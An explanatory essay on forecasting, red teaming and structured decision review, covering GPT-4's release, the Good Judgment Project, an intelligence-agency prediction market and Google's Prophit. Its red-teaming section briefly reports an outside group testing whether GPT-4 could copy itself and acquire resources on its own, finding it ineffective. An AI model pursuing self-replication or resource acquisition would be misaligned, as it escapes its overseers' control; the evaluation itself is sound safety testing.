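# Forecasting, red teaming and structured decision review in frontier AI and biology labs

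## What these practices are and how their value is measured

Calibrated forecasting, red teaming and structured review are practices meant to improve decisions that an organisation must make before it knows the outcome. A forecaster assigns a probability to an outcome that will later be known, such as whether a drug trial succeeds. A red team attacks a plan, argument or system to find its failures before others do. In a structured review, named reviewers assess a decision using fixed questions, written evidence and criteria set in advance.

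A frontier AI lab trains AI models near the limit of current ability. It decides whether to start or continue a training run, whether its staff may use a new model, and whether to release the model and with what safeguards. Some of these choices depend on a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the company's own policy calls for stronger safeguards. A biology lab decides which projects to fund, whether a compound goes into the next trial, and whether a hazardous experiment may begin. Drug companies usually make such choices at decision gates, where a project may not continue until a named person or body approves it. The important difference for measurement is how often a lab sees the results of its decisions. A large drug company sees many trials succeed or fail, while an AI lab releases far fewer models and hopes never to see the worst outcomes.

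### One release decision

OpenAI had to decide when and how to release GPT-4, a language model that finished training in August 2022. According to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company worried, among other things, that the release would speed up a race among developers and lower safety standards. It therefore recruited forecasters to predict how changes to the timing, publicity and commercial terms would affect indicators of such acceleration. They predicted that a further six months' delay and a quieter launch would each reduce it. After six months of safety work, OpenAI released the model in March 2023 without the further delay.

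Red teaming had begun earlier, in August 2022, when OpenAI started recruiting more than 50 outside experts in fields including chemistry, cybersecurity and law. It gave them early versions of the model to attack. One group, the Alignment Research Center, tested whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources on its own, and found it ineffective at this. The Center did not have the final version and could not train the earlier ones further for the task, so its finding does not show conclusively what the released model could do.

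In a structured review, someone with authority would weigh the forecasts and the red team's findings against criteria for release. OpenAI and its partner Microsoft had a joint safety board to review systems before release. According to a New Yorker investigation of April 2026, relayed in Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, Microsoft tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India in 2022 without the board's clearance and against OpenAI's advice.

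It is hard to tell how much the forecasts mattered. OpenAI's published account of them gives no probabilities and no level of acceleration that would have justified waiting. Because OpenAI did not wait, nobody can check the forecasters' predictions about waiting.

### How the practices work

Red teaming includes attacks on both reasoning and technical systems. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2021) is mainly about reasoning, and describes a red team as challenging an organisation's "plans, programmes, ideas and assumptions". AI companies mostly use the term for attacks on a model. OpenAI borrowed a definition that covers both, an effort to "find flaws and vulnerabilities in a plan, organization, or technical system", but its experts concentrated on the model. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) objects to this narrow use and argues that a red team should also examine development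 processes, organisational structures and incentives. An expert who attacks a model may well discover that it gives dangerous advice, but will not discover that the case for its planned release date is weak unless asked to examine that too.

The other difficulty is independence. Traditional red teams are separate from the "home team" that makes the decision, but the UK Ministry of Defence concedes that they take time to form and may be too slow for fast-moving problems. The 2021 edition of its Red Teaming Handbook therefore teaches individuals to apply red teaming techniques to their own everyday work. This takes less time, but it means people check their own plans.

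*A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions* (Daniel Kahneman, Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony, MIT Sloan Management Review, 2019) describes one form of structured review. The decision-makers first list a handful of attributes that matter to the choice. People then rate each attribute on the evidence, independently of the other ratings. The group discusses the decision as a whole, and uses intuition, only after all the ratings are complete. The procedure is based on the structured job interview. In 1956 Kahneman had interviewers in the Israeli army score recruits on six separate traits. A simple average of the scores predicted later performance better than an intuitive overall judgement from an unstructured interview. An intuitive judgement made after the scoring was also useful, and the two together predicted best.

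Sources differ on whether to weight the ratings. Kahneman and colleagues advise against explicit weights, because executives reject procedures that mechanise a decision. *Evaluating Quality of Decision-Making Processes in Medicines' Development* (Bujar, McAuslane and colleagues, 2017) uses a list of ten good practices for drug companies and regulators, including weighting the criteria by ranking or rating them. The list also includes clear roles, explicit treatment of uncertainty and a record that others can audit.

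All three practices follow the same steps. Someone poses a question that evidence can settle, such as "Will the trial meet its main endpoint by June?" rather than "Is the drug promising?" Several people judge it independently. Someone then combines their judgements, gives the result to a person with authority to act on it, and records the decision and what happened afterwards.

Independent judgments are useful partly because averaging them reduces error more. If n people each make errors with variance σ², and the errors of any two people have correlation ρ, the variance of the error in their average is σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n). With ten people, this is 0.1σ² if their errors are uncorrelated, but 0.55σ² if discussion has produced a correlation of 0.5. At that correlation, adding more people can't bring it below 0.5σ². Red team findings shouldn't be averaged, though, because an attack that one expert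 finds still works even if 49 others find none.

### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure of a forecast's accuracy goes back to Glenn Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, written at the US Weather Bureau. In its common modern form the Brier score is

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

where N is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the probability stated for event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and a perfect forecaster scores 0. (Brier's original version also counts the squared error on the event's not happening, which doubles every score.)

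Suppose a project leader gives each of five trials an 80% chance of success, and two succeed. Each success contributes (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and each failure contributes (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64, so the total is 2.00 and the average score is 0.40. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens, and someone who says 40% for all five trials scores 0.24. That 40% is the base rate, the frequency of success in comparable cases, but here it is calculated from the same five trials, so nobody could have known it beforehand. In practice the base rate has to come from earlier cases, as Brier noted when he suggested using climate records for rain.

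| Forecaster | Stated for the two successes | Stated for the three failures | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project leader | 80% | 80% | 0.40 |
| Always 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| Base rate | 40% | 40% | 0.24 |
| Right order, too optimistic | 90% | 70% | 0.30 |

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. The base-rate forecaster is perfectly calibrated here, while the project leader gave an 80% probability to events that happened 40% of the time. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to those that do not. The first three forecasters in the table have no discrimination because each gives every trial the same probability. The last has perfect discrimination but poor calibration, and scores worse than the base-rate forecaster. A manager with money for two trials out of five should still prefer the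 last forecaster to the other three.

To show these properties separately, the score can be split into a penalty for miscalibration, plus the uncertainty inherent in the events, minus a credit for sorting the events into groups with different success rates. Statisticians call this credit resolution, and it is closely related to discrimination. For the project leader, the penalty is (0.8 − 0.4)² = 0.16, the uncertainty is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, and the credit is zero, which gives 0.40 again. Kolassa works through a larger example of 64 predictions with a score of 0.199. The penalty is only 0.012, the uncertainty is 0.249, and the credit is 0.061, so most of the remaining error comes from limited sorting rather than bad calibration.

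The formula also gives forecasters a reason to report what they believe. If a forecaster believes the chance is q but states p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The choice of p affects only the first term, which is smallest when p equals q, so exaggerating or hedging makes the expected score worse.

Five trials are far too few to judge the project leader. If each trial had an independent 80% chance of success, two or fewer would still succeed about 6% of the time. Such a result is suspicious, but five trials for one drug programme may take years, and a shared flaw may make them fail together.

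### When a forecast is worth having

A forecast can be accurate without being useful. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, a group of weather scientists, gives the example of predicting clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, which is nearly always right but helps almost nobody. A forecast has decision value if it leads someone to make a better choice than they otherwise would have.

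A small revision to a forecast can matter more than a large one if it crosses the break-even point. Suppose a project costs 10 to continue and pays 40 if it succeeds. If the probability of success is p, continuing is worth 40p − 10 in expectation and stopping is worth 0, so the break-even probability is 25%. A new forecast that lowers the estimate from 60% to 40% reduces the expected gain from 14 to 6, and the project still goes ahead. One that lowers it from 30% to 15% turns an expected gain of 2 into an expected loss of 4, so the right choice is now to stop, which saves 4 in expectation.

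This assumes that the new estimate is the more accurate one. If the chance was 30% all along, stopping gives up an expected gain of 2.

The same arithmetic shows the most a lab should pay for a forecast before seeing it. Suppose the current estimate is 30%, and further analysis will move it to 15% or 45% with equal chance. Without the analysis, the project is worth 2. With it, the lab would stop at 15% and gain nothing, or continue at 45% and expect to gain 8, for an average of 4. The analysis is therefore worth at most 2. If the estimate were 60% and analysis could move it only to 40% or 80%, the lab would continue either way. The analysis would then be worth nothing, however accurate it was, unless the lab had another use for the number.

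The break-even point can decide which of two equally accurate forecasters is more useful. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) contains an example that fits the project above. Forecaster A says 0% for a sixth of projects, 50% for two thirds and 100% for the remaining sixth. Forecaster B says about 21% for half of the projects and about 79% for the other half. Suppose both are perfectly calibrated, so their Brier scores are identical. When continuing costs 10, a lab earns an average of 11.7 per project by following A and 10.8 by following B. When continuing costs 20, which moves the break-even point to 50%, it earns 3.3 by following A and 5.8 by following B.

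*A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) explains that the Brier score is equivalent to the average regret, meaning the loss relative to the best available choice, across all possible ratios of costs, weighted equally. This average includes ratios that don't apply to a lab facing a single decision, which has only one.

Real weather forecasts also show the effect. *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* (Raeth and Ludwig, 2025) compared a conventional forecasting system with a machine learning model on European temperatures in 2021. The two scored similarly on standard measures at 15 days ahead. The paper then simulated farmers deciding whether to pay for frost protection. For crops that only severe cold would damage, farmers' costs were up to 15% lower with the machine learning model than with the conventional system. For more sensitive crops, they were up to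 11% higher. The study devised its own cost functions and assumed that farmers always choose optimally, so it shows that the rankings can reverse but not how often real users would notice.

For hazards, the break-even point may be far below 25%. If a harm would be a thousand times as large as the benefit of a release, the release is worthwhile only while the probability of harm is below about 0.1%. A lab would then release at an estimate of 0.05% but not at 0.5%. Yet if one of these is the true probability, a forecaster who gives the other worsens their expected Brier score by only about 0.00002. Good scores on everyday questions are therefore weak evidence of how well a lab judges rare disasters.

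### Three kinds of evidence

Claims that a practice "works" can rest on evidence that judgements became more accurate, decisions changed or outcomes improved. Any one of these can happen without the others.

Evaluators measure accuracy by scoring many judgements against what happened, preferably comparing the scores with those of a base rate or another method. This is the easiest kind of evidence to collect, but the examples above show why it does not establish that the judgements improved decisions.

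Showing that a forecast or review changed a decision requires a record of what the organisation would have done without it. The cleanest way to get one is to have the decision-maker write down a provisional choice before seeing the forecast or review. A changed decision is not necessarily a better one. *Probability Contracts* (Chen and Li, 2026) tested an AI service that reports probabilities through two interfaces. In one case the correct probability of an event was 69%, but the service reported 84% through one interface and 97% through the other. The penalty was 1 for a wrong answer and 0.10 for declining to answer, so a user should answer only at 90% or above. The 84% report led to declining, while the 97% report led to answering, with an expected loss of 0.31, about three times the penalty for declining.

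Organisations ultimately want better outcomes, but these are the hardest benefit to demonstrate. A good decision can end badly. The project with a 40% chance of success is worth continuing because its expected gain is 6, but it is more likely to fail than succeed. A reckless decision can also turn out well. Bujar and colleagues therefore separate the quality of a decision process from that of its outcome. They found 13 techniques for assessing the process in drug development or related fields, but no agreed gold standard. Judging only the process is also risky, because an organisation can follow every step on a list and still choose badly.

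Structured review has more evidence behind it in hiring, where dozens of studies support structured interviews, than in strategic decisions. For strategic decisions, Kahneman and his co-authors rely mainly on the analogy with hiring and on a venture capital firm whose members believe the procedure improved several investments. They write that "quantitative effects will take years to assess".

Before-and-after comparisons are often misleading because organisations tend to reform after a bad year, and a bad year is partly bad luck. A lab that starts eight projects a year, each with an independent 25% chance of success, will have at most one success in about 37% of years. If it adopts a new review after such a year, it should expect two successes the next year even if the review has no effect. New managers, easier projects or better technology may also improve results at the same time. Randomly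 assigning comparable projects to the old and new procedures would address most of these problems, but a lab that makes one major decision a year has too few to randomise.

Stopping a project also removes the outcome that would have shown whether stopping was right, which makes success rates misleading. Suppose the lab in the break-even example becomes cautious and cancels every project with less than a 50% chance of success. Its success rate will rise, even though each cancelled project with a 40% chance was worth 6.

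## Forecasting tournaments and structured analysis in US intelligence

Political forecasting is easier to study than a lab's rare major decisions, because hundreds of questions about elections, wars and treaties are resolved within months. From 2011, five university-based groups competed to forecast the answers to such questions in a tournament funded by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which pays for research for the US intelligence agencies. The Good Judgment Project, led by Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, won the tournament. It ran randomised experiments on its forecasters while it competed.

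### Training, teams and superforecasters

*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the first two years of the project, which started with 2,246 volunteers, all with at least a bachelor's degree. About 650 traded in prediction markets, and the other 1,593 stated probabilities directly. The project randomly assigned each person in the second group to no training, scenario training or probability training. It also randomly assigned them to work alone, to work alone but see the distribution of everyone else's forecasts, or to work in a team of up to 25 that exchanged news and arguments on a website. One question was whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office in Italy before 1 January 2012. Forecasters could revise their answers until a question closed. Their pay did not depend on accuracy, but leader boards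 displayed the best scores.

The training took about 45 minutes. Scenario training taught people to imagine more possible futures, use decision trees and avoid predicting too much change. Probability training taught them to look for comparable past cases, average estimates from models, polls and experts, and watch for overconfidence. To use comparable cases on the Berlusconi question, a forecaster would first ask how often leaders in a similar position lose office within a few months.

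The scores below use Brier's original scale, on which always saying 50% scores 0.5 rather than 0.25.

| Condition | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1, alone, no training | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Year 1, alone, probability training | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Year 1, team, no training | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Year 1, team, probability training | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
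| Year 2, alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Year 2, alone, probability training | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Year 2, team, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Year 2, team, probability training | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Year 2, superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

In the middle two weeks of year 1, training alone lowered the score from 0.40 to 0.36, teamwork alone lowered it to 0.33, and the two together lowered it to 0.30. Untrained people who could see other forecasts but not discuss them scored 0.39.

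Training improved accuracy in all four years of the tournament, by between 6% and 12%. It is less clear which lessons mattered. Probability training beat scenario training in the first year's full results, but the two did equally well among people who answered more than 30 questions. In the fourth year, trained forecasters could mark which lessons they had used when explaining a forecast. Forecasts that relied on comparable past cases were more accurate, while lessons from political science made no measurable difference. But forecasters chose when to use each lesson, and comparable cases may be easier to find for easier questions.

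The teams' success does not necessarily contradict the advice to keep judgements independent, because Mellers and colleagues scored each person's own forecasts, not the group's average. Discussion can make every member better informed but also make their errors more alike, so individual forecasts may improve more than the group's average does.

For the second year, the project put the top 2% of forecasters, 60 people, in five teams of 12 and called them superforecasters. In the first week of a question they scored 0.25, against 0.40 for trained members of ordinary teams. If luck had produced their first-year results, their scores should have moved back towards the average, but they improved further. The comparison can't separate the possible causes of this improvement because the project didn't assign people to these teams at random. It had selected them, given them a flattering title and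 put them to work with other strong forecasters. They also made an average of 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 in ordinary teams.

All the groups remained somewhat overconfident. When people gave a forecast of 100% during the first fifth of a question's open period, they were right only about 70% of the time. A surprise could also reverse the groups' usual ranking. On a question about lethal confrontations at sea in East Asia before the end of 2011, the best forecasters started near the base rate of 20% and lowered their estimates as the deadline approached. Then, on 11 December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44 on that question, worse than the 1.31 scored by untrained people working alone.

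### Combining forecasts

The project also had to combine many forecasts into one probability per question. Its best method gave more weight to some forecasters, discounted old forecasts and then moved the average closer to 0 or 1.

Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, give a simple version. A forecast's weight falls to 60% of its previous value with each day that passes, until the forecaster enters a new one. Suppose one person says 80% today and another said 42% two days ago. Their weights are 1 and 0.36, so the weighted average is 70%. The last step replaces this average, p, with

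p^a / (p^a + (1 − p)^a)

where a controls the size of the push. With p = 0.7 and a = 2, the result is 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), or about 0.84. An average of 50% stays where it is, and a = 1 changes nothing. In terms of odds, the formula raises p/(1 − p) to the power a, so odds of 7 to 3 become 49 to 9.

One reason this can help is that random errors near the ends of the scale are lopsided. If the best available estimate is 99%, a forecaster can be too high by at most one percentage point but too low by as many as 99, so errors pull the mean towards 50%. The median avoids this problem.

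The second reason applies to the median too. A forecaster who knows that some evidence is missing will sensibly stay closer to 50%, but the group as a whole may have that evidence. Suppose five people start from even odds, and each sees a different, independent piece of evidence that justifies 60%. Each piece multiplies the odds by 1.5, so someone who saw all five would forecast about 88%. Their average forecast is still 60%, and setting a = 5 corrects it to 88%. If all five had read the same report, however, 60% would already be right, and moving it further from 50% would make it worse.

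Baron and colleagues estimated the best value of a from 80 questions in the first year. For people who rated themselves as more expert, it was 2.43, which lowered the Brier score of their mean forecast from 0.187 to 0.148. For the less expert, it was 3.08, which lowered the score from 0.196 to 0.139. The less expert group improved more and ended with the better score, which is consistent with the idea that its members had been more cautious in their forecasts.

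These gains are probably somewhat overstated. The study chose the extremizing parameter *a* using the same questions on which it reported the scores. It also left out one question it considered misleading, where the mean forecast was on the wrong side of 50% and extremizing would have made it worse. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* raises a related objection, that choosing this parameter gives the analyst an extra degree of freedom.

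In the example above, moving the forecast from 70% to 84% improves the expected Brier score only if such events happen more than about 77% of the time. Overconfident forecasters' probabilities may instead need to move toward 50%, and Baron and colleagues later found cases where the best value of a was below 1, which has that effect.

According to *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean*, extremizing should push a forecast away from the prior probability, which need not be 50%. This matters for rare events. Suppose a certain kind of accident happens in 5% of comparable cases, and a group with varied evidence puts the chance this time at 20%. The simple formula with a = 2 lowers this to about 6%, so a lab using it would see almost no added risk, although the group's evidence pointed towards more danger. That evidence multiplied the base-rate odds by 4.75, from 1 to 19 up to 1 to 4. Extremizing from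 the base rate multiplies the odds by 4.75 again, which gives a probability of about 54%.

### Tests of structured dissent

Intelligence agencies had methods for improving judgement long before the tournaments. Their analytic standards require analysts to address alternative hypotheses and use structured techniques to reduce bias. Richards Heuer, a former CIA officer, developed one well-known technique, the analysis of competing hypotheses. The analyst lists the possible explanations, rates how well each piece of evidence fits each explanation, and favours the one with the least evidence against it.

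David Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami tested this technique in *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy* (2018). They gave intelligence analysts a problem with known correct probabilities. One group had just been trained in the technique and used it, while other analysts from the same cohort used whatever approach they liked. The trained group was better at judging which information was useful, but its probabilities were slightly less accurate. The researchers then reduced the mean error by 61% by adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100% and averaging them across analysts.

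In a premortem, people imagine that a plan has already failed and write down why. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of the PreMortem Technique on Plan Confidence* (2010), Beth Veinott, Gary Klein and Sterling Wiggins had 178 participants assess a university's plan for a flu epidemic. The premortem lowered confidence in the plan more than ordinary critique or listing pros and cons did. The experiment had no outcome to compare with participants' confidence, so it is unknown whether the lower confidence was more accurate. *Back to the Future* (Mitchell, Russo and Pennington, 1989) had earlier found that people produced more reasons for an imagined outcome when they explained it as if it were certain, but it did not check whether the reasons were right.

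A devil's advocate is someone assigned to argue against a group's view. Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers compared such advocates with people who really disagreed, in *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001). Authentic dissenters led others to produce more and better solutions, but the study did not test whether they improved forecasts.

The best evidence that dissent improves accuracy comes from *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (2006). Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues gave 135 groups of three a hiring problem with one correct answer, which members could find only by pooling what they knew. Groups whose members initially agreed on a wrong candidate hardly ever solved it. Groups that began with real disagreement did better, even when no member had initially favoured the right candidate. This suggests that choosing review panel members who already disagree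 is better supported than assigning someone to object.

### The prediction market that analysts did not use

In 2010 IARPA and an office under the Director of National Intelligence launched an internal prediction market on the agencies' classified network. Staff traded points rather than money. For a contract that paid 1 point if North Korea tested a nuclear weapon by a given date, a price of 0.60 implied a 60% chance of a test. Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022) report in *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* that 4,300 people made about 190,000 forecasts. Funding ended in 2020. One person they interviewed estimated that only 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports had ever cited the market.

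The market's accuracy was good, but its advantage over ordinary analysis is less certain than its supporters suggest. The main comparison covers 99 questions drawn from 41 intelligence reports. The reports expressed their forecasts in words, so five experienced analysts read them and inferred probabilities. The market's forecasts missed the outcome by 0.30 on average, and the inferred ones by 0.42. However, the same analysts had given their own forecasts before reading the reports, and these were not significantly less accurate than the market's. The probabilities they inferred also correlated with their own forecasts (0.52), so some of the reports' apparent error may have come from the translation into numbers. Traders could also choose which questions to forecast, which analysts usually cannot.

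No office took lasting responsibility for the market. The National Intelligence Council, which coordinates analysis across the agencies, ran it for a time and then handed it back to IARPA, whose leaders decided that running a permanent service was outside their research mission. The Good Judgment Project's methods had even less effect on reports. The project's training material circulated among analysts, but no one interviewed knew of any attempt to include forecasts like the project's in a finished report.

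Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 national security professionals, most of whom they knew through forecasting projects or academic research. They sorted the answers into five possible obstacles:

| Obstacle | Share of interviewees |
|---|---|
| Bureaucratic politics, including weak career incentives | 60% |
| Decision-makers' lack of interest in probabilities | 56% |
| Lack of awareness that the forecasts were accurate | 48% |
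| Difficulty of use | 8% |
| Lack of transparency | 8% |

These are the opinions of people who already knew about crowd forecasting, so they can't establish what caused the failure, but they do make some explanations more concrete. The market gave junior and senior staff equal standing, and it would have recorded who had been wrong. One analyst had assumed its users were bored colleagues without a real job.

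Some interviewees criticised the forecasts themselves. One argued that important foreign policy choices rarely depend on whether a chance is 20% or 40%. The difference matters only if the better choice changes somewhere between those two probabilities. To pick questions where it does, the market's managers would have needed decision-makers to tell them what they were deciding. Another interviewee complained that the designers had tried to make analysis "more accurate rather than more useful". The market's probabilities also came without reasons, which made them hard to use in a written argument.

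Most interviewees thought the agencies should require analysts to mention crowd forecasts and explain any disagreement with them. Opponents expected analysts to treat this as a formality. Many hoped instead for a senior champion with a budget who would ask to see the forecasts. One interviewee thought a few stories of forecasts affecting major decisions would persuade analysts more than any study of accuracy, but Samotin and colleagues describe no such case.

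Defenders of crowd forecasting say the stakes are high. *Collaborative Intelligence* (Turan, Hickman and Barrett, 2024) quotes Jason Matheny, the head of the research organisation RAND, who says that one percentage point of extra accuracy about strategies would be worth tens of billions of dollars for decisions as expensive as the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. There is little evidence that the intelligence market changed any such decision. CIA's *Limits of Prediction* argues that agencies must change which kinds of analysis they value if they want better forecasts, which is closer to the interviewees' view.

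Public forecasting has the same problem. Metaculus, a public forecasting website, has published well-calibrated forecasts for more than ten years with minimal effect on institutions, according to its former chief technology officer in Asterisk (2026). He now runs a company that sells AI forecasts, so he has a commercial interest in portraying older methods as failures, but he is also describing the limited influence of a project he helped to run.

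### AI forecasters in 2026

AI has since made good forecasts much easier to obtain. Alexander (2026) explains in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that an AI forecaster is usually a general language model inside a program that guides it through a long research process. The program supplies prompts and search tools, and may split the work among several copies of the model.

Metaculus regularly compares a team of its professional forecasters with a team of the best AI systems, or bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bots' average score per question relative to the professionals. A score of zero means the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals won.

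| Season | Bot team's score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The latest gap is far too small to show which team is better (p = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, much worse than the top ten, so adding weak forecasters to an average did not help.

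AI has also matched or beaten the best human forecasters in other contests. In July the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI systems had probably matched skilled human forecasters on its ForecastBench test (de Neufville, *Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026). An AI then won the summer Metaculus Cup, a contest open to humans and bots, becoming the first AI to win one of these seasonal cups (Hindustan Times, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, 2026).

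Alexander (2026) notes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that a team of superforecasters used to cost thousands of dollars and take weeks. An organisation can now get an answer of similar quality without recruiting a crowd or running a market. This solves a supply problem, but the US intelligence prediction market failed mainly because few people with authority wanted its forecasts.

Decisions also tend to need conditional forecasts, such as how the chance of an accident would change if a lab delayed a release. Alexander lists conditional forecasting among the abilities that researchers have yet to establish in AI forecasters. Such forecasts are hard to score, whether humans or machines make them, for the same reason that nobody could check the forecasts about delaying GPT-4.

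## Prediction markets inside Google and other companies

Many companies have tried the kind of internal prediction market that US intelligence analysts ignored. Companies should find such markets easier to use, because the managers who see the prices often control the projects that staff are betting on. Google has run two, and *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google* (2024) describes both in detail. Its author, Dan Schwarz, built the second one. He was formerly chief technology officer of Metaculus and now sells AI forecasts.

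### How bets become a probability

As in the intelligence agencies' market, a contract's price serves as a probability. In *Prediction Markets in The Corporate Setting*, Yagudin, Sempere and Lifland give the example of a contract that pays $1 if an event happens and trades at $0.54, which implies a probability of 54%. Someone who thinks the chance is 70% expects to gain 16 cents by buying at that price, and the purchase pushes the price up, while someone who thinks it is 40% sells and pushes it down.

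The price gives more weight to the opinions of confident traders, who bet more, and of traders who have been right before, who have more points to bet with. The Good Judgment Project had to use a formula to give extra weight to people with a good record.

In a small company market, a trader may find nobody to trade with. Ford and Koch Industries, a basic materials company, solved this with software that always offers to trade, using a pricing rule devised by the economist Robin Hanson. For a yes-or-no question,

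price of yes = e^(y/b) / (e^(y/b) + e^(n/b))

where y and n are the numbers of yes and no contracts that the software has sold, and b is a constant that the organiser chooses. Suppose b is 100 and nobody has traded yet, so the price is 50%. If someone buys 50 yes contracts, the price rises to about 62%. The purchase costs about 28 points, because each contract costs slightly more than the one before. A trader who believes the chance is 62% should stop there. A larger b makes the price harder to move, but it also raises the most that the organiser can lose, which is b × ln 2, or about 69 points here.

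Google's first market had no such software, so employees traded with each other. For the question "How many Gmail users will there be by the end of Q2?", an expert divided the possible answers into five ranges that seemed equally likely. A trader could exchange 1 point for a set of five contracts, one for each range, of which exactly one would pay. If other traders' bids for the five contracts added up to 1.10 points, the trader could sell the set at a profit, and such sales pushed the total back towards 1.

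### Prophit, 2005 to 2011

Bo Cowgill, then a Google employee and later an economist at Columbia University, proposed Google's prediction market, Prophit, after reading James Surowiecki's book *The Wisdom of Crowds*. Several engineers helped him build it in the 20% of working hours that Google let staff spend on their own projects. Prophit opened to all employees in April 2005, and its prices appeared on the home page of the company's internal website. About 20% of Google's employees placed bets over the next three years.

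Google sets measurable objectives every quarter, such as launching a product by a certain date. Prophit had markets on more than 60% of the company-wide objectives. About a third of its markets were on fun subjects, such as the quality of a new Star Wars film, to keep people trading. Prizes totaled $10,000 a quarter, and Google converted each trader's points into raffle tickets. Giving all the money to the top trader would have encouraged people to gamble on unlikely outcomes, which could have made those outcomes look more probable than they were.

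Prophit ended largely because Google meant it to become a public product. Online gambling was mostly illegal in the United States, so Google joined Yahoo and Microsoft in asking the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives, to allow prediction markets. By the time Cowgill lobbied officials in Washington in March 2010, the financial crisis had turned them against looser rules for new financial products. The team could not get engineers for a public launch, its members moved on, and the last markets settled in mid-2011. Cowgill wrote to the group in 2012 that they should have treated the internal version "as a product in its own right". Prophit's closure is therefore weak evidence about whether it was useful to Google's managers.

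### Accuracy at Google, Ford and Koch

The main evidence on accuracy comes from *Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2013), a draft that covers Prophit's first two and a half years, as well as markets at Ford and Koch. The published version (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2015) calls Koch "Firm X". Cowgill had helped create one of the markets he was evaluating.

| | Google | Ford | Koch |
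|---|---|---|---|
| Period | April 2005 to September 2007 | May to December 2010 | March 2008 to January 2013 |
| Who could trade | All employees | Marketing, engineering and design staff | Hand-picked staff |
| Traders | 1,465 | 902 | 57 |
| Markets | 270 | 149 | 1,345 |
| Trades | 70,706 | 9,258 | 12,655 |
| Main subjects | Company objectives, outside events, fun | Weekly sales, new car features | Economic data, commodity prices, politics |

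The researchers used mean squared error to compare the markets' forecasts with those of the companies' own experts. This measure works like the Brier score, but it applies to forecasts of quantities as well as events.

| Forecast | Market's error compared with the expert's | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Ford, weekly sales | 26% lower | 0.104 |
| Google, demand for products | 27% lower | 0.00004 |
| Koch, economic figures in ranges | 8% lower | 0.002 |
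| Koch, economic figures above or below a threshold | 9% lower | 0.002 |

Ford's comparison is the fairest but also the least certain statistically, because it has only 78 forecasts. The company employs specialists to forecast weekly sales so that it can plan production and order parts. Cowgill and Zitzewitz took the market's forecast from just before the specialists issued theirs, and hardly any traders would have been able to see the specialists' forecast. The best-fitting combination of the two put a weight of 0.67 on the market and 0.38 on the specialists, so the specialists still knew something the traders did not. Ford would probably have done better to combine the forecasts than to replace one with the other.

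Google and Koch had no formal forecasts of the quantities their markets predicted, so the researchers inferred each expert's forecast from the ranges or thresholds the expert had chosen for the market. A product manager who divided Gmail's possible user numbers into five ranges may have worked less carefully than Ford's specialists did on a sales forecast. Traders could also see the ranges before they bet, so they only had to improve on the expert's opinion.

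Google's traders were too optimistic about their own company, especially about deadlines, where a manager would most want an honest warning. Contracts that paid if a project finished on time were overpriced by about 24 percentage points, after allowing for other biases in the price. Contracts on demand and product quality were overpriced by 4 and 9 points respectively, but neither figure was clearly different from zero. Contracts on outside news showed the opposite bias.

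Members of a project's team and their friends made about 10% of the trades and tended to be optimistic. They may have wanted to impress management or had too much faith in their own work. New employees were also more optimistic than others. Prices of contracts on good outcomes rose by 3 to 4 points, relative to an average day, after a 2% rise in Google's share price. This effect soon disappeared and seems to reflect mood more than strategy.

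The optimism was greatest in 2005 and had essentially disappeared by September 2007. Traders with good records bet against it and made money, while those with poor records were more likely to stop trading. However, optimism tended to grow during the life of an individual market, so heavy trading did not guarantee an unbiased price. It was close to zero in the first five trades and about 16 points between the 101st and 200th, though only 46 markets had that many.

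Ford's markets on car features did worst. Traders bet on whether a proposed feature would reach a set level of interest in a focus group, and features trading below 70% succeeded much less often than their prices implied. The data cover only the first 15 days, so nobody can tell whether these traders would have improved. Koch's markets were well calibrated from the beginning. Nearly all of them were about outside events, where traders had no work of their own to defend.

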